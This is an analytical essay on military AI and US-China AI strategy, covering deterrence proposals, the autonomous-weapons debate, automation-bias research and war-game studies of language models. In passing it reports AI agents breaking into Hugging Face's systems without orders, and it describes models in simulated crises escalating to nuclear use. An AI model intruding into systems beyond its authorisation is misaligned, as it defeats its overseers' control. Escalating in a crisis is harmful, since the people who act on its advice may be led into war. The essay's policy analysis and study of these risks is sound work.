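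It is also unclear whether governments already behave as MAIM predicts. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States led China in AI by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China responded publicly by agreeing to talks. This could still be consistent with MAIM if China is secretly sabotaging American labs, or would act only if superintelligence seemed imminent. But these events also fit Mazarr's description, in which American officials assume they can stay ahead while Chinese experts see a gradual competition that depends heavily on putting AI to use.

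### Preparing to live with a rival's AI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather make the United States hard to defeat than threaten or outrun China. They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path the technology takes, and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible afterwards. It doesn't try to slow the race down.

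Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats good risk management as a competitive advantage, because a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

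Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, would consider a fortified data centre dangerous because fortification removes the threat of attack that restrains the builder. Mazarr would consider it stabilising because a country that expects to survive an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less to gain by attacking. His argument suits the defence of useful, ordinary AI, but it is less reassuring if the data centre contains a system that could soon disarm everyone else.

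The case for resilience therefore depends largely on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Scientific discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so he doubts that any single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is wrong, extra generators and better cybersecurity won't do much against a superintelligent adversary. Resilience also offers limited protection against a misaligned AI, which could cause a catastrophe without any country attacking another. Still, many of these measures would be worthwhile in almost any scenario, and they don't require China's agreement.

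This approach needs less state control than a national project does. The government could require power companies to protect their networks and pay AI companies to spread their computing over more sites, without taking ownership of the labs. Several competing labs might be more resilient than one, since no single attack could destroy them all.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry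 said it respected the American wording, without adopting it. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He also rejected closer technical cooperation, because a country that is ahead has no reason to open up its work. This is close to the reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma, since he treated the American lead as worth more than anything China might offer in return for slowing down.

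Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, before another meeting between the two presidents during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

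The published terms commit the two governments to talking. They don't limit the size of training runs, ban any military use, provide for inspections or forbid sabotage. A government that didn't disclose a dangerous accident would violate the spirit of the agreement, but it is hard to say which term it would have broken, because neither side has publicly defined what counts as an incident.

An alert channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese data centre without anyone's orders, Beijing might well mistake the intrusion for the kind of sabotage that MAIM describes. A prompt call from Washington might help, but Chinese officials might not believe it, since a government caught hacking would have good reason to blame a runaway AI.

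The call would also require Washington to know what had happened. Because of gaps in both countries' reporting rules, either government could learn of an accident at one of its own labs from the country it harmed. To make the channel reliable, both governments would need to know more about what their own labs are doing. Under an agreement to limit training, each government would also have to be able to stop a training run on its own territory, though it wouldn't have to own the company that started it.

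## Should people worried about catastrophe work on military AI?

Since at least 2017, people who try to prevent global catastrophes have argued about whether to spend time and money on military AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Most wars fall far short of that, so anyone who treats military AI as a catastrophic risk has to explain how a particular use could lead to something much worse.

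### How each use could lead to catastrophe

Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then crashes into it. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The cases that endanger the rest of the world are a swarm cheap enough for mass killing and a clash between two countries' machines that grows into a war before their commanders can stop it. Autonomous weapons could also help a leader stage a coup, though that depends mainly on who commands them.

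Decision-support software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or advises commanders. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) traces it to a program that the US military developed in the late 1980s to plan the movement of people and supplies. The catastrophic risk is that, in a crisis between nuclear powers, the software gives bad advice so quickly or confidently that nobody checks it.

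In cyber operations, AI can find flaws in foreign networks and exploit them. Suppose an intruder gets into the computers that warn a government of nuclear attack. The intruder may only want to spy, but the government may fear that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate, and so strike first. AI agents might also cause such a crisis by breaking in without orders, as OpenAI's agents did on a smaller scale at Hugging Face.

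The most direct way military AI could cause a catastrophe is through nuclear command. An AI system might launch weapons by itself or give a president a false warning of incoming missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automated system might have treated the report as real.

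### Bogosian's case against a campaign

The early debate was mostly about autonomous weapons. In 2017, after Elon Musk and over 100 experts asked the United Nations for a ban, Kyle Bogosian argued that people worried about catastrophe should stay out of the campaign. He had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the US Army.

Bogosian's experience shaped his answer to the claim that killing by machine is especially wrong. He wrote that soldiers memorise rules for when they may use deadly force. In an artillery strike, an observer asks for fire, a separate centre checks the coordinates and a gun crew shoots, but nobody stops to consider whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander who set up bad procedures, and Bogosian thought it could fall on an engineer in the same way.

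Critics also feared that leaders would start more wars if machines did the fighting. Bogosian assumed that civilians make up half of war deaths. If machines replaced all the soldiers, each war would then kill half as many people, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. In his model, that happens only if the extra weight governments give to losing soldiers rather than equally capable machines exceeds a third of the total cost of war. He thought total deaths could either rise or fall.

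He did not expect robots to make tense borders more dangerous either. They react faster than people, but a government can accept compensation for a destroyed machine more easily than for a dead soldier. This has some support from June 2019, when Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be disproportionate.

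Bogosian argued that a ban would do very little about misalignment. A hostile superintelligence could use hacking, manipulation or biotechnology, so it would not need an existing army of robots. Companies would also keep competing over AI with or without a ban. In *On AI weapons*, written as kbog (2019), he again found no compelling reason to oppose autonomous weapons, and thought critics should pay more attention to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

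One of his arguments has held up poorly. He hoped that militaries would be an excellent place to develop safety tests, because nobody would set stricter requirements than those for machines that kill. But Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the main US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't define how much a model must change before the military has to review it again.

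### Aguirre's reply

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2020 that some autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. In his view, weapons of mass destruction differ from guns and tanks because one person can use them to kill a great many people without an army. Killing more people with guns and tanks takes more soldiers.

He imagined a small drone with a bullet and the parts of a smartphone, which a factory could make for $100. If half the drones failed, each death would require two of them, and he doubled the cost again for delivery:

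$100 × 2 × 2 = $400 per death

At that price, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The drones might fit in a shipping container, and they would leave the city standing for the attacker to occupy. Their precision could make them more tempting to use, because an attacker could pick out people by face, uniform or ethnic group.

*What happens when war gets automated?*, a review by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, reports that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. This suggests that Aguirre's price was not absurd. But most of the danger he described comes from weapons that don't need operators, and a drone that needs its own pilot still takes one person per weapon, as a rifle does. Founders Pledge calls "slaughterbots" a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*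 (2026) reports that armies have not yet widely deployed drones that attack independently. The two may differ only in what they count as autonomous.

Aguirre also argued that autonomous weapons would destabilise relations between states. A commander wants a weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit a predictable machine. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons more flexible and faster. Eventually nobody can predict how two opposing swarms will react to each other, or intervene once they start.

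He compared this danger with the soldiers' lives that machines might save. Let *N* be the number of soldiers who would die in a war, *M* the deaths in a nuclear war, and Δ*p* the amount by which using machines raises the chance that the war becomes nuclear. Machines then cost more lives than they save if:

Δ*p* × *M* > *N*

If military AI saves 50,000 soldiers but raises the probability of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people by one in 20,000, the expected deaths equal the lives saved. Small effects on escalation are therefore worth taking seriously. But this doesn't show that Δ*p*, the change in that probability, is positive, and Bogosian's argument about compensation for lost machines suggests that it might be negative.

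Aguirre saw autonomous weapons as a first test of whether states could control dangerous AI together. The weapons were unpopular, AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them, and few companies yet made money from them. A treaty would require militaries to take part in AI governance, which most civilian institutions avoid, and could set a precedent for controlling AGI.

Some readers doubted that it was a good test. AGI might well come from companies trying to do science or sell services, and a weapons treaty might not apply to them. Civilian firms also develop much of what a killer drone needs, such as automatic navigation. A rule requiring human approval might achieve little if the person simply pressed "confirm" every time. One reader worried that a useless treaty would make governments and companies more hostile to the next proposal, though Aguirre thought agreements usually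 make later ones easier.

### From killer robots to nuclear crises

In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), the Founders Pledge researcher Christian Ruhl shifted the argument away from killer robots by recommending that donors study how military AI affects the likelihood of great power conflict and nuclear war. Founders Pledge's summary of this research, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, identifies four main concerns: AI speeds up decisions, people trust its advice too much, complicated systems have more accidents, and military competition may make developers less careful about safety.

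One of the sceptics' better points is that humanitarian organisations already work on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross have all pressed for a treaty, and one more donor would probably make little difference to them. But Founders Pledge considers the strategic risks neglected, because the largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm.

Founders Pledge also agrees with the sceptics that a formal ban is not the most tractable goal. It prefers confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such steps for their navies in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters at sea. Founders Pledge would start with the states most likely to use autonomous weapons, perhaps in talks between just two of them, instead of seeking agreement from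 every state.

In a later review, Founders Pledge claims some success. It funded unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese before President Biden and Xi Jinping publicly agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The talks may have helped, but Founders Pledge isn't a neutral judge of its own grants, and the two presidents might have agreed anyway.

The same review had cited a forecast of the chance that someone would carry out an autonomous assassination by 2025, and it acknowledges that nobody did. In 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 75 percent chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That would be a horrible crime, but it is very far from a global catastrophe, and its high probability is poor evidence that a global catastrophe is likely.

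### Harm to open research

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) deliberately assumes that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. It argues that better weapons would then make the world less stable, because leaders would face less opposition at home to starting a war. A weaker country that couldn't inflict casualties on an army of machines might turn to terrorism instead. With fewer soldiers and journalists at the front, the public would also find it harder to learn about war crimes.

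They also warn that if civilian AI research is useful in weapons, governments may censor publications, restrict researchers' travel and draw universities into secret work, a danger that earlier writers had mostly left out. This would matter for catastrophic risk because scientists in different countries need to compare evidence about dangerous models.

The US and Chinese governments have since tightened controls, including China's travel restrictions on employees of private AI firms. But both also have commercial reasons for these controls, and China's rules seem partly meant to stop foreign companies from hiring its talent. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore remove only one motive for secrecy. Openness also isn't always safer, because publishing some research would help people misuse AI.

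Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) focus on weapons and advisory systems that depend on machine learning, including those that a human oversees. They warn that a model can work well where an army tests it and then fail elsewhere. A system trained in forests, for example, might misidentify vehicles in a desert. They point out that under the Geneva Conventions a civilian object can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre that serves both office workers and an army, or to the researchers who built its models.

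### How much do people trust a machine's advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. The participants had to identify aircraft in a military scenario. After giving a first answer, they could receive a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and then change that answer. The descriptions made some advisers sound more competent than others.

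Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the adviser's supposed competence also affected the results. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could leave them more gullible than no training would. But the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, and its participants were ordinary adults who faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

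In a 2024 study that Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people in a simulated drone mission decide whether to fire and then hear a robot's opinion. In the larger of two experiments, participants reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed, although its advice was random. They knew it was a simulation, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a person who approves a strike has used their own judgement.

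### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments on whether AI advice would be dangerous. In each simulation, copies of one language model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic messages to nuclear attack. Some simulations began calmly, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

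All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be a safe and helpful assistant. These models are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

In 2025 Yasir Atalan, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues published a test of seven newer models on 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. The models also tended to suggest milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An army that switched suppliers might therefore change the advice its officers get without noticing.

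In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give way, and threats provoked escalation more often than retreat. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive under a deadline.

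The 95 percent is a result from a game and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The designers of a game decide which crisis the players face, what they can do and how they win, so a game about nuclear escalation encourages players to escalate. A model may also treat the game as fiction. In the Vals AI tests, more commercial models agreed to identify military targets when told it was for a game. Real leaders have advisers who object, allies who call them and families they want to protect, and they don't normally let a chatbot make the decision.

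Comparing models with human players is more informative than looking at the absolute numbers. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices differed from the experts' in important details. Even this comparison doesn't reproduce real command, because experts in a game don't have to live with the result either.

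Simulations are most useful for finding faults. They can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline or the name of a country, and a military could refuse to use the model until someone fixes this. They can't give the probability that the model would start a war, because that also depends on how often commanders ask for its advice, how often they follow it and what their opponents do next. Experiments in which officers make timed decisions with a faulty adviser would provide more relevant evidence than models playing each other.

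### What governments have decided

The US military has moved towards giving AI more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without telling the public. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

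American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the main policy, requires reviews and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which can mean much less than approving each shot. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, so these requirements may already have changed.

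The Pentagon is also reorganising to use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt, which is preparing the new command, issued the memo two months after Defense Secretary Hegseth proposed the command. Aguirre's hope in 2020 that few powerful interests would defend autonomous weapons is now out of date.

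Most countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons want a treaty, but the main military powers don't. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

The matter then went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one country can block a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, the parties agreed only to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)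 reports that the expert group doing this work can recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so a treaty is still possible.

This is a discouraging result for Aguirre's first test of AI arms control, but it may have more to do with the forum than with AI. Campaigners could leave the convention and write a treaty among willing states, as they did for landmines in 1997, though it would not bind the countries most likely to fight each other with swarms. The United States and China have made promises about nuclear launch and AI incidents without waiting for a wider agreement.

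### Which work is worth doing?

The ratings below are judgements about additional effort aimed at preventing a global catastrophe, so they give little weight to other good reasons for working on weapons.

| Use | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Very high | Moderate | Good for launch decisions, harder for warning and advice |
| Decision support and targeting | High in a crisis between nuclear powers | High | Fairly good, through testing and training |
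| Cyber operations | Possibly high, with little direct evidence | High for escalation, low for ordinary defence | Good for defence, poor for restraint |
| Autonomous weapons | Moderate, but higher for cheap swarms | Low for a humanitarian ban, higher for accidents and escalation | Poor for a ban on major powers, fair for rules about incidents |

The case for working on military AI is strongest in nuclear command, where very few people need to agree and no leader has much to gain from a computer that can start a nuclear war without permission. Some strategists disagree, arguing that automation could strengthen deterrence by guaranteeing retaliation. AI's role before a launch order is a harder problem, since a president who keeps sole authority to launch may still rely on an AI system to decide whether an attack is under way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI from launch decisions even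 with human oversight, and either ban or tightly restrict its use in nuclear advice. Foreign inspectors could hardly verify such limits, so much of the work would have to happen inside each country's own command.

Decision support is easier to overlook than killer robots. The Geneva talks don't cover it. Acheson (2025) describes a separate UN process on other military uses of AI, but the resolution that began it called only for views and a report. Progress doesn't depend on a treaty, though, because an army benefits from knowing when its own software is wrong. Researchers can help design tests of how the software performs in unfamiliar conditions, and psychologists can find out which training reduces automation bias. The obstacle is secrecy, since outsiders rarely see the systems or the mistakes.

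For cyber operations, the arguments about catastrophe go well beyond the evidence. Aguirre and, in 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues set them aside. Companies and governments already spend heavily on ordinary cyber defence. An agreement to keep AI agents out of nuclear warning and command networks would address the worst case, but spies won't readily give up a valuable target, and a victim may not be able to prove who broke in. Protecting those networks seems more worthwhile than asking rivals to promise restraint.

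Autonomous weapons get the most public attention of any military AI issue, but people who care only about global catastrophe have the weakest reason to join the campaign against them. The exceptions are work on cheap swarms that target people and work on what two armies should do when their machines collide. For example, a rule that an unmanned aircraft must identify itself or withdraw after a warning might prevent a war, and generals could accept it without giving up the aircraft.

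Autonomous weapons might be more precise, which complicates any broader ban. *The Future of War* (Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis, 2019) considers weapons that decide within the limits of an ethical code, and *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to continue developing them. If they would spare many civilians, a ban could lead to more deaths. The Prindle Institute responds that data on precision are hard to find, and sees little reason to think such weapons would be more precise than ones that need human approval. For now, this is a reason to demand evidence from supporters of autonomous weapons. Greater precision would also do nothing to prevent escalation between nuclear powers.

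Someone who thinks misalignment is by far the greatest danger has less reason to move into military AI. Bogosian is probably right that banning armed drones wouldn't stop a superintelligence. Military work would help indirectly, by making governments less hurried and less willing to trust a system they don't understand. An alignment researcher who already knows how to find hidden faults in a model could help a good deal by testing one that an army plans to use in a crisis. A diplomat or former officer who knows how nuclear warnings reach a president probably has more to offer on military AI than on technical alignment.
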